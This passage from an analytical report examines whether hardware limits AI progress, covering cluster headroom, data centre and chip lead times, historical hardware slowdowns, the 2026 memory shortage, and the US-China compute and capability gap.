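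Unknown clusters and training runs also bias the estimate, in opposite directions. Headroom is higher than it appears if the dataset misses the largest cluster, and lower if a developer keeps its largest run secret. Pilz and colleagues found official confirmation of which cluster was used for only a third of the 25 largest known runs.

### How long it takes to build a cluster

Headroom tells us how long developers can keep going without new machines, but we also need to know how quickly they could get them. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that this is taking longer as clusters grow, and that compute growth would soon slow as a result. They define lead time more broadly than the decision-to-cluster lag used here, as the time from planning a new model to deploying it, but their estimates mostly concern the hardware:

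| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

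The estimates come from individual cases. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 A100s to its research cluster. A chip factory waits 12 to 18 months for new equipment, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, and then has to install it and bring production up to standard. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expected construction in Arizona to take about three years, and permits can add more time.

Edelman and Ho conclude from these estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead time. They also argue that investors won't fund a thousandfold expansion at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. Investors would rather fund a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times would therefore slow growth as well as delay individual projects.

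OpenAI, for example, was estimated to have more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, the expected date is around 2035.

The five-year delay depends on the claim that investors wait for one site to earn money before funding the next. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so if lead times grew by a year for each tenfold increase, and companies planned for it, the cluster would be less than two years late. The rest of the five years comes from assuming that delays accumulate from one expansion to the next. A company that starts its next site before the last one has earned anything avoids much of that accumulation.

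Edelman and Ho acknowledge other reasons the delay might be smaller. Investors might learn to judge a model's economic value from benchmarks, before anyone deploys it. Builders can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government in a hurry could shorten a project by spending heavily at the start. Robots or AI systems might one day speed up design and construction. The estimate of the extra lead time is also imprecise. Their main figure is a year for each tenfold increase, but elsewhere in the essay they say it might be four months instead of eight.

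They also limited the claim to a company's total stock of compute. Even if that stock grew more slowly, they expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, because developers could use up headroom by moving chips from other uses to training.

### The sites of 2026

The largest sites have grown faster than this argument would imply. According to Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year. Prometheus had 760,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026, about 50% more than Pilz and colleagues had projected for the leading cluster in June. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a site can contain more than one cluster. Frontier AI hardware therefore shows no slowdown up to mid-2026 either.

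Construction times match Edelman and Ho's estimates more closely. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, at $32 billion and its construction time at about two years. That is at the low end of Edelman and Ho's range for a project of this size. The largest sites generally go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data but reports a wider range, from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

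The difference may come from the choice of end point. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate when land clearing began, when the first building started operating and when the whole site reached one gigawatt of power. The 3.6 years probably run to the full gigawatt. Without direct evidence that a building has started operating, Epoch AI assumes that it opens 150 days after it gets a roof, provided that power and cooling are in place. These measurements all leave out the months or years of planning before land clearing, so they understate lead time.

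Because sites are built in phases, a company can begin training long before a site is finished. Abilene had the equivalent of 130,000 H100s in September 2025, 250,000 in December and 510,000 the following May. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected it to reach a million in November. A developer that waited for the complete site would start training more than a year later than one that used the first buildings.

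Companies also overlap their projects. Meta evidently didn't wait to see what Prometheus would earn before starting on Hyperion, its largest planned site. Epoch AI's record of Hyperion begins in December 2024, ten months before the first chips were running at Prometheus. Edelman and Ho had expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030. The June 2026 projection puts 3.7 million H100 equivalents there by January 2028, though none were running when it was made.

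A shortage of financing could still bring back the waiting that Edelman and Ho describe. In 2026 Epoch AI's researchers judged from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. They also found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow or draw on savings, which gives lenders more say over the next expansion.

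Even without a slowdown, the largest site may soon have little spare capacity. Grok 4, released in July 2025 and still the largest known training run a year later, used about 100,000 H100 equivalents. Relative to that run, Prometheus had a headroom of 7.6 in May 2026. But developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them. If the hardware required for the largest run had kept growing 3.4× a year, it would have reached almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by May 2026, and Prometheus's headroom would have been only about 2.6.

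On the same trend, the largest run would need about 1.2 million H100 equivalents by July 2027. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will hold the record from July 2026, with 1.1 million, until a Google site reaches 2 million in October 2027. The record should then rise to 3.5 million in November. For a few months before October, no single site would be large enough for the run, so developers would have to train for longer, spread the run over several sites or accept a smaller model. This projection is tentative because it depends on construction schedules and on a trend that no known run has followed since Grok 4.

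A slowdown that begins with investment would take years to affect models. If investors had cut back in late 2026, most sites due in 2027 would already have been under construction. With a two-year lead time and a six-month cluster lag, the first affected models would appear in 2029, or later if there were still headroom by then.

### From a new chip to a frontier model

Slower improvement in the chips themselves would also take years to affect the largest models. The table measures chip lags from NVIDIA's announcements. For each generation, it lists an early large model and a later one trained on a much bigger cluster.

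| Chip and announcement | Early large model | Chip lag | Later, larger run | Chip lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, May 2017 | Megatron-LM, September 2019 | 28 months | GPT-3, May 2020 | 36 months |
| A100, May 2020 | Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | 17 months | GPT-4, March 2023 | 34 months |
| H100, March 2022 | Inflection-2, November 2023 | 20 months | Grok 3, February 2025 | 35 months |
| GB200, March 2024 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 23 months | – | – |

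NVIDIA trained Megatron-LM on 512 V100s and worked with Microsoft on Megatron-Turing NLG. Inflection used 5,000 H100s. These models were very large for their time, but their clusters were modest by later standards. OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for GPT-4, and xAI had at least 100,000 chips for Grok 3.

The three later runs all came about three years after the chip, but this pattern depends on which models are included. Megatron-Turing NLG also used more compute than GPT-3, so counting the first record on each chip would give 17 months for the A100 instead of 34. The table also leaves out models from Google, which trains on its own chips, and any model whose developer hasn't said what it used. The GB200 entry is particularly uncertain, because OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.3 Codex with these systems but other developers may have used them earlier without saying so. For example, OODA Loop's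 *xAI's Colossus 2* reports that Colossus 1 had about 30,000 GB200s in 2025.

Much of the chip lag is the time it takes to make and install enough chips. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the V100 supplied more than 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021, although NVIDIA had announced its successor, the A100, in May 2020. The A100 became the most common chip only by 2023. The H100 supplied more than half of installed performance by July 2024, more than two years after its announcement. AI 2027 likewise gives 2023–2024 as the peak years of use for the H100 and 2025–2026 for the B200, the processor in GB200 systems.

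Developers can respond to a disappointing chip generation by buying more chips, if they can get the power and the money, so performance per chip is slow to limit training. If NVIDIA had launched a chip in late 2026 that was barely better than the last, the first large models trained on it would probably have come out in 2028, and the largest in 2029. By contrast, a shortage of existing chips could affect a cluster due to open within months.

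## What past hardware slowdowns did to progress

Headroom can hide the effects of a hardware slowdown for years, so short slowdowns are a poor test. The longest candidate was early in the history of AI, when the machines most researchers used hardly got faster for about thirty years.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this period in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), measuring computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. (An instruction is one basic step of a program, so MIPS and FLOP/s aren't interchangeable.) General computing power rose about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, or 1.47× a year. By Moravec's account, AI programs got almost none of the increase:

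| Period | Machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | comparable to a supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | – | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

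Hardware in general kept improving as fast as before in these years, but AI researchers used the gains to get cheaper machines and more of them, so the speed available to a typical program stayed flat. After 1990 prices stopped falling and speeds rose instead, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. *AI's Sudden Boil*, Moravec's later summary, gives 1,000 MIPS for 2000.

If machine speed determined how fast AI advanced, the field should have made little progress before 1990 and much more afterwards. Moravec thought it did. By 1998 programs could read text and recognise speech, and robots could drive across country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS.

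The best evidence comes from the few applications that kept access to the largest machines throughout, including oil exploration, satellite image analysis and chess. Computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity. The best programs' ratings rose from 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. So one branch of AI had growing computing power in those decades and made steady progress. But chess suits fast computers unusually well, because a program can play better just by examining more positions. We can't assume that more computing power would have improved translation or reasoning in the same way.

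In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that his own adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were good enough for human-level AI and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. It is hard to tell whether methods or hardware held the field back, because the two changed together. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, had about 100 times the computing power of a typical program of the 1980s. It also learned its word patterns from hundreds of hours of recorded speech. Moravec argued that faster machines had made such learning practical, since carefully handwritten programs did best at 1 MIPS. That is plausible, but it means that the historical record would look much the same whether the field had lacked methods or speed.

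Funding cuts could also explain the slow progress. American support for military-related research fell sharply as the Vietnam war ended, and AI laboratories spent the 1970s on ageing PDP-10s. Such cuts would slow research even if computers didn't matter, because laboratories could hire fewer people. In the early 1980s funding improved and research groups multiplied, but most still used computers that ran at about 1 MIPS. If a lack of researchers had been the main problem, progress should have picked up then. Moravec gives no measure of progress in the 1980s outside chess, so we can't check whether it did.

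In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to matter for AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, funders could have sped up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec answered that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have put them about seven years ahead. But he also thought that ten researchers with supercomputers couldn't do enough trial and error to build human-level AI, so he conceded that the number of researchers matters as well as their hardware.

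The 1 MIPS figure is wrong if the fastest machine in AI was what mattered, because some laboratories had a Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors. Moravec replied that these machines were much slower in practice than on paper. In 1992 his robot-mapping program never got more than about 40 MIPS from one with 4,096 processors, when an ordinary workstation supplied 20. But he also writes that widely available computers had reached 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s, so the freeze was less complete than the 1 MIPS figure suggests.

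Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples came from fields that needed so much computing that many AI researchers had avoided them. Those researchers chose problems that seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program had, and faster machines might have helped much less with those problems.

Data on training compute suggest that the freeze hurt some kinds of AI more than others. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to 19 milestone systems from 1952 to 2009 and found that training compute doubled every 21 months, roughly as fast as general computing power. On that trend, it rose about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, from about 7 × 10⁵ operations to 8 × 10¹⁰. A 1-MIPS machine could have handled both amounts. At one operation per instruction, it would have needed less than a second for the 1960 amount and just under a day for the 1990 amount. Decimal arithmetic often took several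 instructions per operation, so training would have taken longer in practice, but researchers could wait a week for a program to learn.

A robot has to interpret images as it moves, so it can't make up for a slow computer by running a program for longer. Moravec estimated that following a road from video takes about 100 MIPS. By that estimate, a 1-MIPS machine could not have driven at a useful speed. The argument is therefore fairly strong for robotics, vision and live speech, but weak for AI as a whole.

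### The TOP500 after 2013

The effect of the slowdown at the top of the TOP500 is easier to test, because we know when it happened and researchers have since estimated the training compute of hundreds of models. If public supercomputers determined how fast machine learning advanced, growth in training compute should have slowed soon after 2013, and landmark systems should have become less frequent.

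Training compute kept growing rapidly and machine learning milestones kept arriving while supercomputer growth slowed. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train notable models had grown 4.1× a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. GPT-3 used about 670,000 times as much compute in 2020 as AlexNet had in 2012, while the speed of the fastest listed supercomputer rose only about ninefold. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Google published the Transformer in 2017, and GPT-3 followed three years later.

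Developers kept training compute growing mainly by spending more. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). If compute in those runs grew about 4.2× a year, higher spending accounts for roughly 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest presumably came from chips that did more training per dollar.

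Machine learning also started out using very little computing power. The fastest listed machines were far faster than AlexNet or GPT-2 needed, and the Transformer needed even less hardware than GPT-2. Google's researchers trained the larger of the two original Transformer models in three and a half days on eight graphics chips, so a faster Tianhe-2 would not have helped them.

The simple claim that slower growth on the TOP500 delays machine learning milestones is wrong for this period. These landmarks might have come even sooner if public supercomputers had kept up their old growth, but only if faster machines in government laboratories somehow helped companies that train on their own chips. Government orders do help pay for chip development, but AI chips improved quickly anyway.

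We still don't know whether slower growth in the performance of the machines developers use for training runs would delay machine learning milestones. Growth in the leading company clusters didn't slow in the years with good data, so the 2013 slowdown in supercomputer growth could not have tested this.

### The slower trend from 2016 to 2022

Growth in training compute for the very largest models appeared to slow for a while. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, it doubled every 9.9 months (2.3× a year) across 16 unusually large models from late 2015 onwards, compared with every 5.7 months (4.3× a year) across 72 models of more ordinary size since 2010.

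The evidence for a difference was never very strong. The 95% intervals, 7.7 to 17.1 months and 4.3 to 9.0 months, overlap. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. When they looked only at record-setting runs and left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time barely changed, from 7.2 months before 2016 to 7.5 months after.

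They nevertheless suggested several possible causes, including the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. Demand for home-working equipment had risen while bad weather and trade disputes disrupted supply. In 2021, graphics cards sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price. NVIDIA reportedly struggled to supply its A100, and an analyst described users queuing for chips.

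The other suggested explanations had less to do with supply. Splitting a huge model across many chips was difficult, and few teams had mastered it. Budgets may have been reaching their limits. OpenAI had $500 million of computing credit from Microsoft, and if that was its whole budget, no training run could cost more. Companies may also have kept their largest models secret, in which case the slowdown was only in what outsiders could see.

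The chip shortage began more than four years after the slower trend started, too late to be the main cause. If it had been responsible, growth should have continued at the old rate until 2020, dropped, and recovered after 2022.

Most of the estimated slowdown disappeared with later data. By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates and had adopted its top-ten definition of frontier models. In the new analysis, growth at the frontier fell only to 4.2× a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9), nearly twice the earlier estimate of 2.3×. Growth probably slowed in 2018, and the whole estimated range, October 2016 to August 2019, comes before the shortage. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero lowers the recent rate to 3.3×, so the result still depends on how those two models are treated.

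The period from GPT-3 to GPT-4 spans almost the whole shortage. Training compute rose 67-fold in 34 months, or about 4.5× a year. Extrapolating from GPT-3 with the ten-month doubling time would have predicted about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute.

The shortage may still have had some effect. Large customers often get scarce chips first, so smaller developers may have suffered more, and OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 earlier if chips had been plentiful. The slowdown that most closely matches the shortage is among the largest language models, and Epoch AI dates it to around June 2020. If the shortage had caused it, growth should have recovered afterwards, but it stayed at about 5× a year until May 2024, well after the shortage ended. A simpler explanation is that language models started far below the largest AI systems and grew unusually fast until they caught up in 2020.

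Epoch AI offers a possible explanation for the slower growth in training compute after 2018. Until then, machine learning experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so developers could expand them quickly on small clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain. We would expect this slowdown if hardware starts to limit training once developers have used up the spare computing power. However, Epoch AI isn't confident in the explanation, which also doesn't establish that slower growth in compute delayed milestones. The ECI can't show whether milestones came further apart after 2018 because it starts in 2022.

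### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Another way to estimate how much hardware matters is to follow a field for decades and compare its results with the computing power it used. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, did this for five fields. Their chess data run from 1957 to 2019. Their weather data come from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US government's weather agency. For each field they fitted a line of the form

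performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

where b is the gain from ten times as much computing power. They also calculated how much of the variation in performance the line explains, and got between 49% and 94%.

If these estimates are right, a hardware slowdown would substantially delay progress. The computing power behind chess programs grew 38% a year, so it took about seven years to increase tenfold, which added 242 points on the Elo chess rating scale. At half that exponential rate, the same improvement would take about fourteen years.

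Two quantities that both rise steadily will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other. In the weather data, the calendar year alone explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of NOAA's computing power. Anything else that improved steadily over those decades, such as satellite coverage, would match the fall in forecast errors almost as well, but the regression attributes the entire fall to computing power.

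Thompson and colleagues were aware of the problem and ran a second test on changes instead of levels. It asks whether unusually large jumps in computing power came with unusually large jumps in performance. A steady shared trend can't produce that pattern. In most of the fields, far less of the variation is explained:

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained, levels | Variation explained, changes |
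|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | error lower by 0.33 °F | 94% | 37% |
| Weather, 4–7 days ahead | error lower by 0.30–0.36 °F | 73–92% | 0–8% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |

Protein folding is the exception, but the test used only four changes between five systems. The effect was not statistically significant for forecasts four to seven days ahead.

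The second test probably understates the effect of hardware. It tests for an immediate response, but programmers may need years to make good use of a new machine. Errors in the data also matter more when we look at small changes. For chess, the two tests also use different samples, with 31 observations in the first and 82 in the second.

The predicted effect of a slowdown depends heavily on the choice of test. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year. By the first estimate, growth in computing power supplied about 34 of those points, and halving that growth would have slowed progress by about 45%. In the second test, a tenfold increase in computing power added only 93 points. At that rate, growth in computing power supplied about 13 points a year, and halving it would have slowed progress by about 17%.

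A model fitted to two steady trends can also give impossible estimates. BP's computing power rose 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, this should have raised the share of successful wells by about 228 points. To match the actual success rate, the model also estimates that drilling became harder, lowering the success rate at any given level of computing power by 14 points a year, or almost 300 points over the period. Neither change is possible, because a success rate must stay between 0 and 100%.

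Thompson and colleagues argue for causation mainly from engineering experiments. For example, NOAA can test whether a faster computer would help by letting a forecast run for two hours instead of the usual one. Companies have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on larger machines, which they probably wouldn't have done if the machines didn't help. These are good reasons to believe that more computing power improves forecasts and oil surveys, but we can't tell from them how much of the historical improvement came from it.

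Better methods clearly contributed, and some of them also led people to use more computing power. A new search technique greatly improved Go programs in 2006, and in 2008 the developers of one program, MoGo, moved it to supercomputers. In the regression, a jump in computing power like that counts in favour of hardware, even though the new method came first. In a chess experiment that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power.

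Testing one fixed program separates the effect of computing power from that of better methods. The team behind Rosetta@home, which predicts protein structures on volunteers' computers, ran its program with varying amounts of computing power. Thompson and colleagues describe the gain from a tenfold increase as 3–8%, but the coefficients in their table imply a gain of less than one point out of 100. In the competition data, a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 6.7 points. If the table is right, better methods such as DeepMind's AlphaFold probably account for most of the progress that appears to come from computing power in the competition data.

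### The memory shortage of 2026

The current hardware shortage is in memory chips. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep their processors busy. According to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the leading producer, SK Hynix, had reportedly sold its entire output for 2026. New factories cost $15–20 billion and usually take several years to start production. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last through mid-2027 and supply to stay short until at least late 2028. That forecast deserves some caution because memory companies benefit when buyers rush to order.

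The effects measured so far are on costs rather than training. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The consultancy Deloitte projects that the largest cloud companies will spend about 30% of their 2026 data centre investment on memory and 36% in 2027, mostly because of higher prices.

A rough calculation suggests that higher memory prices alone would cause only a short delay. If memory's share of a fixed budget rises from 30% to 36% purely because of price, the share left for everything else falls from 70% to 64%, so a company can buy about 9% fewer complete systems. Training compute growing fivefold a year would make up that shortfall in about three weeks. Budgets can also grow. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

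A limit on the number of memory chips would be much more serious. CSIS expects data centres to take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. Even if carmakers, phone makers and all other buyers gave up their share, data centres could get only about 43% more memory. Further growth would have to come from new factories or from designs that need less memory.

The leading AI developers could keep growing for longer than data centres as a whole, because they can outbid other users for a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI thinks they could take much of the remaining share within a few years, but the shortage could end before it limits the largest training runs. If it does limit them, the first sign would probably be large sites opening late or with fewer chips than planned.

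Training could also slow even if construction isn't delayed. Demand for running models is growing much faster than the computing power available for it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A company that can't buy enough chips to serve its paying customers may divert chips from its researchers.

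## What unequal access to hardware shows today

The effect of hardware on past progress is hard to isolate because methods, budgets and data changed along with the machines. Comparing developers at a single date removes part of this problem, because they can all read the same published papers and download many of the same models but have very different amounts of hardware. If hardware limits progress, developers with less of it should reach each level of capability later. The most important gap is between the United States and China, and the American government has deliberately widened it.

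### Export controls and the compute gap

The US has restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, according to The Decoder. NVIDIA then made weaker chips for the Chinese market, including the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. New rules blocked the H800 in October 2023, so NVIDIA designed the even weaker H20. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, and NVIDIA sold none in China in the quarter that ended that July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. President Trump later approved exports of the much stronger H200, but Egypt Independent reported that China had not yet cleared imports of it. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

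Chinese chips replace only a small part of what the export controls block. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei should have more Chinese-made memory by then, but Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times.

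Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among China's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. Horinger reached that size in August 2026, two years after the first site in Epoch AI's data reached 80,000. By early 2028 it should have the equivalent of 141,000, about 4% of the 3.5 million projected for the world's largest site in late 2027.

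Slow construction doesn't explain the gap. Horinger's first building was running 20 months after land clearing began, which is typical of the large American sites. But its computing power is expensive. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the equivalent of one H100 costs about $79,000 at Horinger, compared with roughly $32,000 at Stargate Abilene.

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. It also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. China would then have the equivalent of about two million H100s, not much more than the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI alone.

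### How many months behind

To measure the lag in months, researchers ask when the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI used 16 benchmarks in five fields to estimate the abilities of 35 models, weighting each field equally. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, had about twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

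Other methods give similar results. On the ECI, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In METR's tests on long software tasks, DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the best models of late 2024.

The lag seemed to shrink in July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in one public ranking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 showed that the size of the lag depends heavily on the test. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that gives a lot of weight to agents and short programming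 tasks. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, based on a preliminary score of 155.5 that scaling01 calculated.

These figures measure how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level. The followers can take longer than that to reach the leaders' current level. Using trends in ECI scores, scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would take 8.6 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April.

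More recently, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. Much smaller figures have also been published, but they measure differences in scores rather than time. For example, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%. On the ECI, 3% of GPT-5's score of 150 would be 4.5 points, and the best models have recently taken about four months to gain that much.

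### Is the lag too short?

A country with a seventh of its rival's computing power, and a fourteenth at the largest sites, is only months behind. That seems to count against the claim that hardware limits progress. However, AI has been improving so fast that even a large difference in compute is worth only a few months. If two developers use the same algorithms and their training compute grows at the same rate, the formula for the interval between milestones also gives the lag:

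lag in years = ln R ÷ (ln g + ln a)

Here R is the leader's training compute divided by the follower's, and g and a are defined as before. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, a sevenfold gap in compute produces a lag of about seven months, and a fourteenfold gap produces a lag of about nine months.

So the observed lag is close to what the claim predicts. But the test is easy to pass, because algorithmic progress of 2× to 50× a year gives predicted lags anywhere from about four to fourteen months. R should also compare individual training runs, and the gap between two countries' totals is only a rough substitute.

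Epoch AI's estimates for individual models allow a closer comparison. The scores come from the version of the ECI in use in December 2025, and the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
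| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

GPT-5 used about 16 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. If five ECI points take 3.5 times the effective compute, as Ho and colleagues' model implies, GPT-5 should have scored 11 points higher. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months later, and algorithmic progress in that time would reduce the expected difference to about nine points. The actual difference was five, so Moonshot did about as well as we would expect from a developer with three times its compute.

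### Distillation, hidden chips and easy tests

Chinese developers may have made up for some of the missing computation through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another and so benefits from a training run it couldn't have carried out itself. Just Security describes disclosures by three American companies in February 2026. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

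In September three US security agencies went further, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies named six companies and said distillation had narrowed the gap and reduced the compute the companies needed. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

The American companies and agencies stand to benefit from this explanation, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the models improved. scaling01 tried to estimate when the effect began from scores on the Artificial Analysis index. Between August and October 2025, Chinese developers' scores began to rise faster than those of American developers, even though the Chinese developers had fewer chips. This could be a sign of distillation, but scaling01 doesn't consider the estimate particularly good,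 and points out that catching up is easier than leading because the leaders have shown what works.

Chinese developers also found ways to use less computation. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), credits them with reducing the complexity of attention roughly tenfold. Attention is the step in which a model relates each piece of text to all the others. Burke thinks they found this improvement because they couldn't simply buy more chips. Attention is only part of a model's work, so total computation would fall by less than tenfold. Even so, scarcity plausibly speeds up this kind of research, and richer competitors can also use the methods once the Chinese developers publish them.

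Hidden chips probably have a fairly small effect on how far China's models lag. Without the smuggled third of its stock, China would have about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, and by the lag formula its models would be only about six weeks further behind. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled, and even the top of that range would shorten the lag by less than three months. Estimates of each country's share count chips by location, so they can also miss chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. Chips stockpiled before each round of controls helped mostly in the early years, since newer chips now outperform them.

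The estimated lag depends on the choice of benchmarks. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched models released about two months earlier, not eight. It scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. A developer can tune a model for a public test, even unintentionally, but not for one the developer has never seen.

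Kimi K3 showed a similar pattern. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, 24 of them for vision or agents and none for cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by the British and American governments in which K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test of 41 tasks, K3 never took full control of its target, while the best American models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

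Private tests can have their own bias. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares open and closed models on eight private and nine public benchmarks, warns that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which makes the gap look larger. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro on chips it rented and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. The Decoder still suspects CAISI of a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's figures show a widening gap while Artificial Analysis's show a fairly constant one.

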